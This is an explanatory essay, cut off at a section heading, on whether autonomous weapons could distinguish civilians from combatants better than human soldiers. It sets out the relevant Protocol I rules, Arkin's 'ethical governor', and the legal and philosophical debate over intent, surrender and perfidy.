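# Could Autonomous Weapons Tell Civilians from Combatants Better than Human Soldiers?

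## What the law requires a soldier or weapon to distinguish

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. One of its central rules, the principle of distinction, lets them direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or other protected people. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons against incoming missiles since about 1980. Lawyers, roboticists and philosophers disagree about whether autonomous weapons aimed at people could follow the principle of distinction more reliably than human soldiers.

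### The treaty rules

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the principle of distinction in detail. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes this branch of law, holds that the basic rule still binds those states as customary law, which applies to countries whether or not they have joined a treaty. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) builds on that position.

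Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between combatants and civilians and between military objectives and civilian objects, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Other articles determine the legal status of particular people.

| Person | Lawful target? | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the armed forces, other than medical and religious staff | Yes | Articles 43 and 48 |
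| Civilian | No | Article 51(2) |
| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Yes, but only for as long as that lasts | Article 51(3) |
| Medical and religious personnel | No, so long as they stay out of the fighting | Article 15 for civilian staff, the First Geneva Convention for military staff |
| Fighter who is in enemy hands, clearly surrendering, or incapacitated by wounds or sickness | No, on condition of no hostile act and no attempt to escape | Article 41 |
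| Person who may or may not be a civilian | No, counts as a civilian | Article 50(1) |

Here, "protected person" means anyone in a "No" row, though the Fourth Geneva Convention defines the phrase more narrowly. Lawyers call a captured, surrendering or incapacitated fighter *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Article 41 protects such a fighter if the attacker recognises the condition or should recognise it in the circumstances.

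The last row is the rule of doubt, but the treaty does not state how much doubt triggers it. In the ICRC's reading, attackers must assess whether there are enough indicators to warrant an attack, and the Protocol adds a presumption of civilian status.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must choose weapons and methods that keep incidental harm to civilians to a minimum, and they must call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty of verification into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding which legal category the person or object falls into, and fixing which individual person or object the attack will strike. Eyesight, or a good camera, helps mostly with gathering information. These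 duties bind people, not equipment, so saying that a weapon "distinguishes" means that its operators can meet their own obligations when they use it.

The law permits an attack on a correctly identified military target even when the attacker knows that civilians nearby will die, provided that the attacker has taken the required precautions and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage. Some civilians therefore die in attacks where no one mistook them for fighters.

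### Status, conduct and regained protection

The entries in the table call for different kinds of recognition, some much harder than others. The easiest is recognising a visibly marked status. Regular soldiers wear uniforms, and article 44(3) obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. An observer with a clear view has to match clothing to a known pattern. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Wood (2026) defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot comply with the principle. Wood treats identifying tanks and jets as a fairly simple exercise in object recognition, and thinks uniforms make people easier to identify too. But a uniform can mislead, because army medics and chaplains also wear one, and an emblem may be all that distinguishes them from the soldiers beside them.

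Conduct is harder to judge, because a civilian who joins the fighting usually wears nothing to show it. The attacker has to work out what the person is doing and sometimes why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If the motive is personal gain, the theft is not direct participation in hostilities and the thief keeps protection from attack. A thief who is helping the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the participation lasts. The two thefts could look identical to a soldier or a sensor. Wood's list of difficult cases includes lookouts, people who call in mortar strikes on a mobile phone, people who carry supplies to combat units, and people who lay improvised bombs. Other cases are plainer because the act itself shows participation, as when someone points a rifle at soldiers and fires.

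The hardest task is usually noticing that a person who was a lawful target a moment ago no longer is one. The observer has to reverse a judgement that was correct, possibly within seconds. Soldiers have no single agreed way to surrender. Some states, including France and Belgium, read a white flag as surrender, while others, including the United States and Canada, read it only as a wish to negotiate. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a weapon may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line in search of a medic. Some signals are also false. Feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status in order to betray an enemy's trust is perfidy, which article 37 prohibits when fighters use it to kill, injure or capture, but soldiers still have to judge whether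 a white flag is genuine.

Wood thinks critics overstate what the law requires. Article 41 protects a fighter who *clearly* expresses an intention to surrender, so an attacker doesn't have to guess at unexpressed intentions, and a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. What an attacker should recognise also depends on what the attacker can reasonably know, a standard from the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial held after the Second World War. A pilot strafing a trench can't hear the screams or see the missing limbs that an infantryman clearing it can. By the same reasoning, the standard for a weapon would seem to depend on its sensors and its distance from the fighting.

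The ranking is rough. Two empty hands in the air at ten metres are easier to interpret than a phone call on a rooftop.

### Uniformed armies and fighters in civilian dress

Combatants are easier to distinguish from civilians in wars between uniformed armies than in wars where fighters dress like everyone else. Between uniformed armies, an attacker mostly has to recognise marked status, and much of that involves vehicles and equipment. Conduct matters less, because an enemy soldier who is not *hors de combat* is a lawful target whether shooting or asleep. In an insurgency, fighters wear no uniform, so an attacker has to rely almost entirely on conduct. Carrying a rifle is weak evidence where civilians arm themselves for protection. Wood accepts that in such a place, when no fighting is under way, it would be practically impossible for an autonomous weapon to tell fighters from civilians, but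 adds that human soldiers are no better off. Both would have to hold fire until the person did something hostile.

Wood links this contrast to the legal one between international and non-international armed conflicts, but admits that the two do not match exactly. The Second World War was international, yet civilians in some regions took up arms in large numbers. Some of the guerrilla wars in Central America were internal conflicts between recognisable forces. In their present war, Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults. Surrender and wounds are also as common among soldiers in uniform as among other fighters, so a soldier or weapon must still recognise when someone has regained protection.

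### What counts as an autonomous weapon

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes the US Department of Defense's definition as typical of the standard view. It covers any weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against such weapons, use much the same wording. So does a group of government experts that has met at the United Nations. Its members adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group's definition specifies *lethal* systems, but Lundgren and Wood object that this excludes very little, because falling debris from a destroyed missile can also kill. The wording matters somewhat in practice now that states have agreed to spend two years drafting an international instrument, a step well short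 of a binding ban, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

When an autonomous weapon "selects" a target, the usual assumption, as Sari explains, is that people have chosen the category and the weapon finds members of it. For example, an operator might set a weapon to look for vehicles of a certain type. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect (heat, shape, movement, sound or a radar return) with a target profile, the set of sensed features used to identify a target, and strikes when the two match. The chair of the expert group told delegates, in another UN transcript, that a system is still autonomous when a person has fixed the class of targets in advance. But according to the ICRC, the person who activates the weapon does not know which individual or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

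This definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers landmines, missiles that home in on radar emissions, and Phalanx, the US Navy's radar-guided gun for defending ships. Phalanx entered service in 1980 and can search for a threat, evaluate it, track it and fire without operator input during the engagement. An armed drone that hunts people over a town belongs to the same legal category, but its recognition problem is very different, because an incoming missile has no civilian counterpart. According to the ICRC, autonomous weapons are currently used mostly as Phalanx is, against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and nearly always under a human operator's supervision. Good results in those conditions are poor evidence of what would happen in a street. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) accordingly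 singles out weapons whose target profile represents a person.

Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people to approve, fall outside the definition. They may draw on far more data than any drone can carry, but according to Sari, they inform a decision to use force and do not apply force themselves. The ICRC also excludes them, as long as a human makes the decision.

### Two kinds of error

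A soldier or weapon can make two kinds of mistake when classifying people. Mistaking a protected person for a lawful target (a false positive) may kill a civilian or a prisoner. Mistaking a lawful target for a protected person (a false negative) leaves a fighter free to go on fighting, and perhaps to kill civilians or the soldier who held back. The law requires attackers to treat doubtful cases as civilian, so it accepts more false negatives in return for fewer false positives.

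For a given observer, the two errors trade off. A soldier ordered to wait for stronger evidence will shoot fewer civilians but also fewer fighters, and a weapon that never fires produces no false positives. A machine's low rate of false positives therefore means little unless we also know its rate of false negatives under the same conditions.

The base rate, or the share of lawful targets among the people observed, also matters. Suppose an observer correctly classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians. Among 10,000 people at a front, 9,000 of them soldiers, the observer marks 8,550 soldiers and 50 civilians as targets. Among 10,000 people in a town with 100 hidden fighters, the same observer marks 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so more than four in five of those marked are civilians. This is another reason, besides the missing uniforms, why both soldiers and machines find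 it so much harder to tell fighters from civilians in an insurgency.

"Better than a soldier" can mean several things. It can mean fewer false positives, which a cautious setting might achieve on its own. It can mean fewer errors of both kinds, which requires telling civilians from combatants more accurately. It can also mean less total harm, which may be possible even with more errors. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians usually inside. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The bomb makes no false positives, since it doesn't classify anyone, but the drone kills fewer civilians. Wood concludes that the law would favour the drone and even require it. That conclusion rests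 on a comparison with a bomb, and soldiers entering on foot, able to tell a mop from a rifle, might spare more civilians than either weapon, at greater risk to themselves.

Total harm also depends on how often commanders use a weapon. A weapon that misidentifies civilians as combatants half as often per mission as a soldier does, but goes on three times as many missions, will kill more civilians by mistake.

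Those who expect machines to do better argue that a weapon has no fear, anger or fatigue and no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait for clearer evidence before firing. Critics answer that identifying who is protected requires understanding context and intention, which matching sensor readings to a target profile does not provide.

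## The argument that machines without fear or anger would make fewer mistakes

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case that machines could follow the law of war better than soldiers, and built a prototype with US Army funding. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites an Army survey from the Iraq war, in which angry troops were more likely to mistreat civilians, and lists explanations for war crimes: revenge after heavy losses, contempt for the enemy, poor training, unclear orders, frustration, and pressure to produce a high body count. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect ordinary people to obey the law amid the horror of battle, even after training.

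### Why a machine might do better

Much of the argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether the figure in a doorway is holding a rifle may be killed while waiting to find out. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, so it can wait to find out before firing. Wood's earlier paper, *The Problem with Killer Robots*, adds that when a target is unclear, a robot can go closer to see whether the gun is a toy or to hear what people are saying, which no army could reasonably ask of a soldier. *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020) also points out that a machine has no inherent right of self-defence, whereas a soldier does and may fire in the sincere but mistaken belief that someone is about to attack.

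A robot has no fear, anger or wish for revenge. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin argues that modern war puts people into conditions that no human being was designed to function in, and that a significant number of them will break the law as a result. He does not think soldiers are generally cruel.

Under stress, people also tend to accept information that fits their beliefs and to distort or ignore the rest, a weakness robots need not share. Arkin calls this tendency "scenario fulfillment" and thinks it was one reason the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

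Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that penetrates walls and instruments that detect sound and ground vibration. Robots could combine those readings with reports from other sensors and from human sources faster than any person could. A robot in a squad could also record violations by anyone on the battlefield, which might make the soldiers around it behave better.

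Nearly all of this concerns what designers could build. Robots "need not" put their own survival first and "can be designed" without emotions that cloud judgement, but an army might order a different kind of robot.

### The standard, and Arkin's conditions

Arkin does not expect any robot to be perfectly ethical. The 2010 paper sets the goal of robots that comply with international law and "outperform human soldiers in their ethical capacity under comparable circumstances". A robot that makes few mistakes in an empty desert would not meet this standard just because a soldier makes more in a city. In 2013 Arkin added that the robot must achieve this without doing its military job worse, which rules out a weapon that avoids mistakes by hardly ever firing.

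By 2020 Arkin's standard had shifted slightly, from obeying the law more often than soldiers do to outperforming them "with respect to noncombatant casualties". Wood's example of the small drone and the bomb showed that casualties can fall even when a weapon mistakes civilians for soldiers. Arkin also argued in 2013 that existing law already forbids using these weapons until they can demonstrate adequate distinction, so outperforming soldiers isn't his only test. Whether it would be morally sufficient is a separate dispute. In *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) told the Army that 66 per cent of respondents to his laboratory's online survey wanted to hold robots to higher ethical standards than soldiers, even though the typical respondent was a young American or western European man who liked robots.

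Arkin sets strict conditions on use: robots should work alongside soldiers, not replace them, in narrow and highly specific situations, and should be introduced carefully and gradually. The 2013 paper supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, and the 2020 article says that states should ban the technology if it cannot reduce harm to civilians. Arkin still thinks a ban is premature before anyone has done the research, and accuses Human Rights Watch of inconsistency because it had seen a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities. Human Rights Watch (2016) has dismissed defences of this kind as speculation about future technology. In a chapter published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin judged that software for ethical behaviour was "likely a decade or two away" from the battlefield, which means 2027 at the earliest.

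One of these conditions is that the robots would at first be used in wars between states, not for counterinsurgency. Yet the survey of troops comes from Iraq, where soldiers were fighting insurgents among civilians whom many of them distrusted. Anger and revenge may well do most of their damage in the kind of conflict where Arkin would not use the robots at first.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) criticizes autonomous weapons, though he accepts that they might become more reliable than people against ships, aircraft and tanks in a limited area. But someone firing at a radar track probably makes few mistakes out of hatred for civilians, so any advantage against these targets would have to come from better sensing or steadier attention.

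### The ethical governor

Arkin's group tried to implement the argument in software, which they called an "ethical governor" after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds. The software sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out, and checks every proposed use of lethal force.

1. The robot's perception system puts a possible target into a class, such as "combatant", and attaches a measure of certainty to that label. The control system proposes an attack.
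2. The governor turns the available information into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or near a hospital.
3. It checks those statements against a list of prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when its forces may fire. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack.
4. It then looks for an obligation, meaning a positive instruction from human commanders to attack this sort of target. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
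5. If the proposal survives, the governor estimates the harm from each available weapon and release position and searches for the least harmful one that would still destroy the target. It compares that harm with a limit that rises with the military importance of the target.

If λ is the certainty of the label and τ the minimum certainty that the operators set before the mission, the weapon may fire only when

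λ ≥ τ, **and** no prohibition applies, **and** at least one obligation applies, **and** expected harm ≤ the limit for that target.

Even when no rule forbids attacking a target, the machine may not attack it until someone has ordered attacks on targets of that kind. Two people must authorise any change to the rules that encode the law of war, while mission-specific rules are easier to change. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) designed a companion program, the "responsibility advisor", to address who is responsible for a mission, and they also considered what follows when an operator overrides the machine.

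### A funeral in a cemetery

The group demonstrated the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, inside a zone where it has permission to attack. Its control system proposes an attack, as it does in these demonstrations for every enemy target it identifies. The governor records that the target is an identified gathering of troops, inside the zone and close to a cultural landmark. The software counts a cemetery as such a landmark. A prohibition covers any identified target near one, so the governor blocks the attack without considering obligations or expected harm. The aircraft resumes its patrol, and the planning system receives the reason for the refusal.

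In a second scenario, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy itself, and the orders require engaging enemy convoys. The governor rejects a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, then finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. It permits the attack because the limit for this target allows a little harm to civilians. The designers made up the weapon data and the harm limits for the demonstration.

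In both scenarios, the simulation identified the targets, so the software did not have to tell fighters from civilians. A rule about a place stopped the first attack. Suppose a wedding party gathers in an open field inside the zone, and the perception system confidently labels it a gathering of enemy troops. No prohibition applies because there is no landmark nearby, and the software is obligated to attack because its orders cover gatherings of troops. It also underestimates the harm to civilians because it counts the guests as combatants. The governor would apply every rule correctly and still permit a massacre.

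The certainty threshold is meant to catch such cases, but it works only if the measure of certainty is accurate. When the system gives a certainty of 95 per cent, it should be right about 95 times in 100. Whether it is depends on the base rate as well as the sensors. The observer in the earlier example was nearly always right about the people marked as targets at the front, but usually wrong about those marked in the town. A machine that applied the certainty levels from the front to people in the town would fire far too often. With accurate estimates, it would hardly fire there at all unless it could gather much better evidence, and a machine that hardly fired would have difficulty meeting Arkin's condition about military performance.

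Arkin's group called accurate discrimination between targets a major assumption of its research, and the 2010 paper lists algorithms for telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining". The 2013 paper adds the problem of recognising people who are *hors de combat*. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the governor withholds fire and tells friendly forces to take a prisoner, but something else has to detect the surrender. Sparrow makes the same criticism but concedes that better computer vision might make the problem manageable.

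Human officers have faced almost exactly the cemetery case. In July 2006 US forces in Afghanistan watched more than 100 Taliban fighters from a drone and decided not to strike, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. After a long observation, they had concluded that the group was in a cemetery and probably holding a funeral. NBC News reported that Army officers had wanted to fire missiles but the rules of engagement prevented them. One officer described excitement at finding the group, then frustration. At least in this instance, the officers followed the rules despite their emotions. A fair trial would compare a robot that has a governor with soldiers who, like these officers, have clear rules and a superior watching, because a frightened nineteen-year-old acting alone would be too easy to beat.

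The case also shows how much depends on who writes the rules. Connecting Vets' *Looser rules, more civilian deaths, a Taliban takeover*, an investigation based on more than two dozen interviews, found that looser rules of engagement for US forces in Afghanistan led to far more civilian casualties. A governor programmed with those rules would have enforced them as written and blocked only what its legal prohibitions covered.

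### Whether a machine would wait

Arkin's premise about self-preservation is his most convincing. If nobody dies when the machine is destroyed, the usual reason for firing early disappears. But an army may have other reasons to fire early. Wood accepts that losing an expensive machine matters somewhat morally, and that keeping it out of enemy hands may matter too, but argues that neither outweighs a human life. A commander who has only two such machines left, or who is about to lose an important target, may disagree, and the commander's side sets the threshold for firing.

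The risk to nearby soldiers is a bigger problem. A robot has no life of its own to protect, but Arkin wants robots to fight alongside soldiers, and a man on a roof may shoot one of them while the robot waits to be sure whether he is a combatant. The 2020 article says that a commander can sacrifice a robot to protect both civilians and friendly forces, but this works only when the robot can shield them. Often the choice will still be between a risk to a possible civilian and a risk to a soldier.

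The demand for speed also discourages waiting. Sparrow lists rapid decisions among the main military reasons for wanting autonomous weapons, and Arkin also complains that battle now moves too fast for human judgement. An army that buys a weapon for its split-second reactions is unlikely to have it watch a doorway for ten minutes. Speed and patience can coexist, since a fast computer may use a short wait better than a person would, but they conflict whenever the enemy is also fast.

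The machine must also detect when its judgements are unreliable. Sparrow objects to proposals that a robot should refer hard ethical questions to a human operator, arguing that if we can't trust its judgements, we can't trust it to identify the unreliable ones. This is too strong as a general rule, because a system can be poor at a task and still give a usable estimate of its own error rate. But the objection applies fully to situations unlike anything the designers tested, which are common in war.

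Wood argues in this earlier paper that if a robot can take its time, get close and aim better than any person, it seldom needs to kill, so making it lethal would be wrong. Arkin's reasons would then be reasons for autonomous weapons that disable people and against those that kill.

### What calm cannot correct

A machine without fear or anger would avoid the mistakes those emotions cause, but it is unclear how many there are, and some of the worst errors have had other causes. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten members of one family. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) quotes a source who says that such incidents are "almost always an intelligence assessment problem", although one person's remark cannot establish how often this is true. A machine working from the same mistaken assessment in Kabul would have had no basis for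 withholding the strike.

Arkin's own list of explanations for war crimes supports this. Using robots would remove revenge and frustration, but not unclear orders or an enemy nobody has clearly defined. Pressure for a high body count would also remain, because it affects the commanders who decide what the robot should attack. The 2010 paper also lists reasons why armed groups kill civilians on purpose, including strategic advantage and the wish to punish a population. Arkin is right that robots don't think this way, but a government that has adopted such thinking as policy could write it into the robot's instructions and would no longer have to worry that its soldiers might refuse.

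In the same paper, Arkin warns that pilots who drop bombs from the other side of the world can pretend they are not killing people and so feel no regret. If emotional distance makes people more willing to kill, then emotion must sometimes restrain them. Arkin seems to agree, since the laboratory also built a mechanism that imitates guilt and changes the robot's behaviour after it has done harm. In the laboratory's survey, 75 per cent of respondents opposed giving a military robot anger, but 59 per cent thought sympathy would be beneficial. The premise is therefore defensible only in a narrower form, in which the designer leaves out anger but finds some substitute for mercy.

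### Expectations, sensors and reporting

Drone operations offer good support for Arkin's worry that people see what they expect to see. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* describes an American drone crew who could not make out any weapons among the people they were watching. The crew seem to have taken this as a sign that the group was hiding weapons, not that it was unarmed, and they soon began calling the people "military-age males". The episode supports Arkin on this premise but weakens his premise about self-preservation, because the aircraft had nobody on board and the crew's freedom from personal danger did not make them patient or open-minded.

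Software would not have grown more suspicious out of excitement. But Wood concedes that robots can pick up human biases from training or programming. If the designers had built the system to treat men of a certain age as probable fighters, every copy would have made the crew's mistake from the start. However, engineers can test a program on thousands of recorded scenes and correct the errors they find, which is harder to do with a crew.

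Arkin's premise that machines will have better sensors is his least controversial and perhaps the easiest to overrate. Better sensors help with only one part of Sari's duty of verification, gathering information. Radar that penetrates walls can show four people in a room, but not whether they are a family or a bomb-making cell. Quickly combining sources helps when the sources are independent, but if three reports all come from one mistaken informant, a system that counts them separately will assign a higher probability to the error.

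The proposal that robots should report violations has a different weakness, which is that a machine does not need a weapon to report them. An unarmed drone or a camera on a soldier's helmet could record the same events, and either might discourage abuse just as well, provided someone outside the unit sees the footage.

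## The argument that distinction requires understanding context and intention

Arkin's ethical governor can apply its rules only after other software has classified people as combatants or civilians. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that machines cannot do this, because it depends on what people intend and on what their behaviour means in a particular place. Several lawyers and philosophers reply that the law seldom requires anyone to know what a target is thinking. They say soldiers respond to outward signs, such as a uniform, raised hands or a rifle pointed at them, and a machine with good enough sensors could respond to the same signs.

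### Sensing, definitions and common sense

Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, made a technical version of the critics' argument in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). He wrote that robots lacked adequate sensing, a definition of a civilian that programmers could code, and the common sense soldiers use to interpret a battlefield.

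He wrote that cameras, infrared detectors and lasers might show that something was a human being, but little else. British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras just by wearing hoods. Recognition software has improved greatly since 2012, so his argument about sensing now depends on test results.

The law also lacks a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into instructions. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in full, but Protocol I defines a civilian negatively, as someone who is not a combatant, and Sharkey reads the 1949 Geneva Convention as relying on common sense.

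This was a fair objection to programs that follow written rules. It has less force against software that learns from labelled examples, which can find chairs in photographs without anyone defining a chair. But combatants are harder to label correctly than chairs. An analyst who labels footage of a man on a roof in a besieged town may have no way to find out what he was doing there. If analysts label him a fighter because he looked like one, the software will learn their guesses.

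Sharkey uses the Harpy, an Israeli munition, to show how little information a weapon may have about its surroundings. The Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives onto the radar if it isn't a friendly one. It cannot tell whether the radar belongs to an anti-aircraft station or stands on the roof of a school. The example doesn't quite fit the problem of distinction, because an enemy military radar is a military objective wherever it stands, and the danger to the children underneath raises the separate question of excessive harm. But it shows that a weapon can match its target profile perfectly and still fail to detect that the building is a school, which a person looking at it would notice first.

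Sharkey also warns against judging software by its name. He borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained that researchers named programs for what they hoped the programs did, such as UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested using a name like G0034 instead, to see whether anyone would still be convinced that the program understood anything. Similarly, a program called a surrender detector may only detect raised arms. Whether that is enough depends on what else the law requires an attacker to recognise.

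### Intentions and emotions

The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello argued in a book chapter, also from 2012, that a soldier among civilians often has to attribute intentions to people to work out who is a combatant. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller quotes their remark that a robot unable to tell fear from anger would find it very hard to assess someone's intent. For example, a man running towards a checkpoint may call for opposite responses depending on whether he is terrified or enraged.

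Human Rights Watch (2012) built on this in a report that called for a ban. It argued that one way to determine people's intentions is to understand their emotional state, which only a soldier who has emotions can do. In its example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier could share her fear and see that the children were playing, while a machine might register only two armed people and a third running towards it.

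It is plausible that attackers must sometimes judge what people are about to do, but it doesn't follow that they need emotions of their own to do it. In the words that Human Rights Watch quotes, Guarini and Bello claim only that a system without emotion cannot predict other people's actions "based on its own states". That rules out the method of imagining oneself in the other person's place. A doctor who has never had a panic attack can still recognise one from knowing what they look like and when they happen. To exclude machines altogether, Human Rights Watch would have to show that no learned method of this sort could work, but it only asserts that technological fixes could not supply the missing ability.

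The lawyers dispute the argument's other step. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that targeting decisions do not involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. Heller quotes Sassòli as writing that even a human fighter never knows another person's intent and need not inquire into it, but responds only to objective indications of danger. But Sassòli supports autonomous weapons only if they can perceive the information that the law makes relevant and apply the law to it, and if people can ensure that the weapons do nothing their makers did not want.

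Both lawyers answer that if a soldier can see that the guns are toys, shooting the children is unlawful even if they hate the soldier and want to kill him. Pointing a toy is not direct participation in hostilities, so a soldier or machine only has to recognise what the objects are. If the toys look real, Heller thinks the mother's words are the best evidence, and software may be able to translate them when a foreign soldier would not understand. If she yells nothing as clear as "toy" or "play", Heller concedes that a human soldier would be better at understanding why she was afraid and seeing that the children were playing. He regards such cases as exceptions and maintains that in most combat situations intent makes no difference to whether someone is a lawful target. How often such exceptions arise depends on the kind of people the weapon encounters.

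### A soldier in uniform

The two sides largely agree that outward signs are enough to identify an enemy soldier who is in uniform and fit to fight. Human Rights Watch's objection concerns fighters without physical markings. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, even suggests that a weapon might find enemy troops by looking for any human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection characteristic of a firearm. Heller points out that an attacker may strike a uniformed soldier anywhere and at any time, whatever the soldier intends, so the weapon only needs to recognise the uniform. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood adds that the weapon must do so about as well as a human combatant in a similar situation.

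Sparrow's method would not work everywhere, because it ignores clothes. At a front line with no civilians nearby, it would find soldiers, though some might be friendly. In a district where herders carry rifles, it would mark the herders as enemy troops. A weapon that relied on uniforms instead would still have to identify which people in uniform were medics or had stopped fighting.

### A fighter raising their hands

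Sparrow grants that machines can already find some kinds of military target but argues that recognising surrender is a further problem. A weapon that has picked out an enemy soldier must also detect when that soldier has dropped the rifle, left cover and put both hands up, and detecting what people are doing is harder than detecting that they are there. The signs of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit. Sparrow therefore concludes that recognising surrender is fundamentally a matter of recognising intentions, and identifies three. The soldier intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, intends the enemy to notice this, and intends the signal to be so plain that missing it would be unreasonable. The signal must be this plain because surrender works somewhat like a promise, in that giving the signal properly is itself what changes the soldier's status from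 lawful target to protected person.

Heller answers that surrender depends on how the soldier acts. A soldier who has decided to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target, while one who raises both hands gains protection even if the enemy suspects a trick. The ICRC's commentary on Protocol I describes the usual signals. Soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, or cease fire and come out of shelter with a white flag. Aircrews waggle their aircraft's wings, and ships lower their flags. According to Wood, some autonomous platforms can already recognise such gestures.

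Heller is right that in the plain case, when a fighter has put down his rifle and raised both hands, the attacker can recognize surrender without any insight into his mind. But Heller describes the signals as a limited set, and the commentary passage he quotes reads more like a list of examples, since it opens with "in general" and goes on to "another way". The treaty's test is whether the fighter "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. Someone with a broken arm can do that with one hand, and a man who has dropped to his knees and is waving his shirt at a drone has probably done it too. A weapon programmed to recognize only the listed signals might kill both. Someone has to decide what counts as clear, whether a soldier on the spot or an engineer who sets a threshold months earlier.

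Article 41 also protects a wounded fighter who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, which again requires interpretation. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a sentry robot that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may only have been knocked down by the blast, or may be faking an injury, slightly wounded, or wounded too badly to pose a threat. A camera might record much the same image of a body on the ground in each case.

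Wood would allow weapons that cannot recognise incapacity to attack only people who are clearly not incapacitated. Sparrow considers a similar limit for surrender, under which a weapon would attack only forces that were firing at the time. He accepts that such forces have clearly not surrendered, but objects that the limit would remove much of the weapon's military value. He also considers changing the convention for surrender so that every military unit carries a beacon that signals surrender in a form machines can detect. He doubts that any of these measures would entirely solve the problem.

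False surrender makes the task harder still. Sparrow expects that if a weapon spares anyone with raised hands, enemy troops will raise their hands whenever it finds them and resume fighting once it has gone. The weapon probably couldn't take them prisoner. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, similarly argues that machines that have to behave morally need sophisticated cognitive faculties even in simple settings, because people may try to trick them.

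Heller replies that soldiers can't reliably detect perfidy either. Fighters have feigned protected status for centuries, and they would have stopped if it didn't work, because a man who puts down his rifle to fake a surrender exposes himself to attack. This shows that the trick works often enough to be tempting, but not that soldiers fall for it as often as machines would. A desperate man may try a trick that succeeds only one time in five. A trick that fools one machine is also likely to fool every other machine running the same software.

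But unlike a weapon that shoots a civilian, one that is deceived by a false surrender spares a lawful target, so the army using it is the first to suffer. Protected people are in danger later, if commanders lose patience and have the weapon disregard suspicious signals. Sparrow and Heller disagree about whether that could ever be legitimate. Sparrow thinks attackers may sometimes strike people who are signalling surrender, when it is reasonable to conclude that they are cheating. Heller thinks attackers must honour the signal until the person does something that contradicts it, such as picking up the rifle again. A weapon could follow Heller's rule by continuing to watch the person's hands, but to follow Sparrow's it would have to judge whether a unit that had cheated once was cheating again, and outward signs would not be enough for that.

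Heller's reply also assumes that a machine need only match real soldiers. Sparrow suggests that people might reasonably expect it to perform as well as a soldier who makes every reasonable effort to check, or even close to perfectly. Not all critics go that far. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Sparrow helped to found, accepts that the principle of distinction cannot demand perfection of machines when people are incapable of it.

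### A farmer with a rifle

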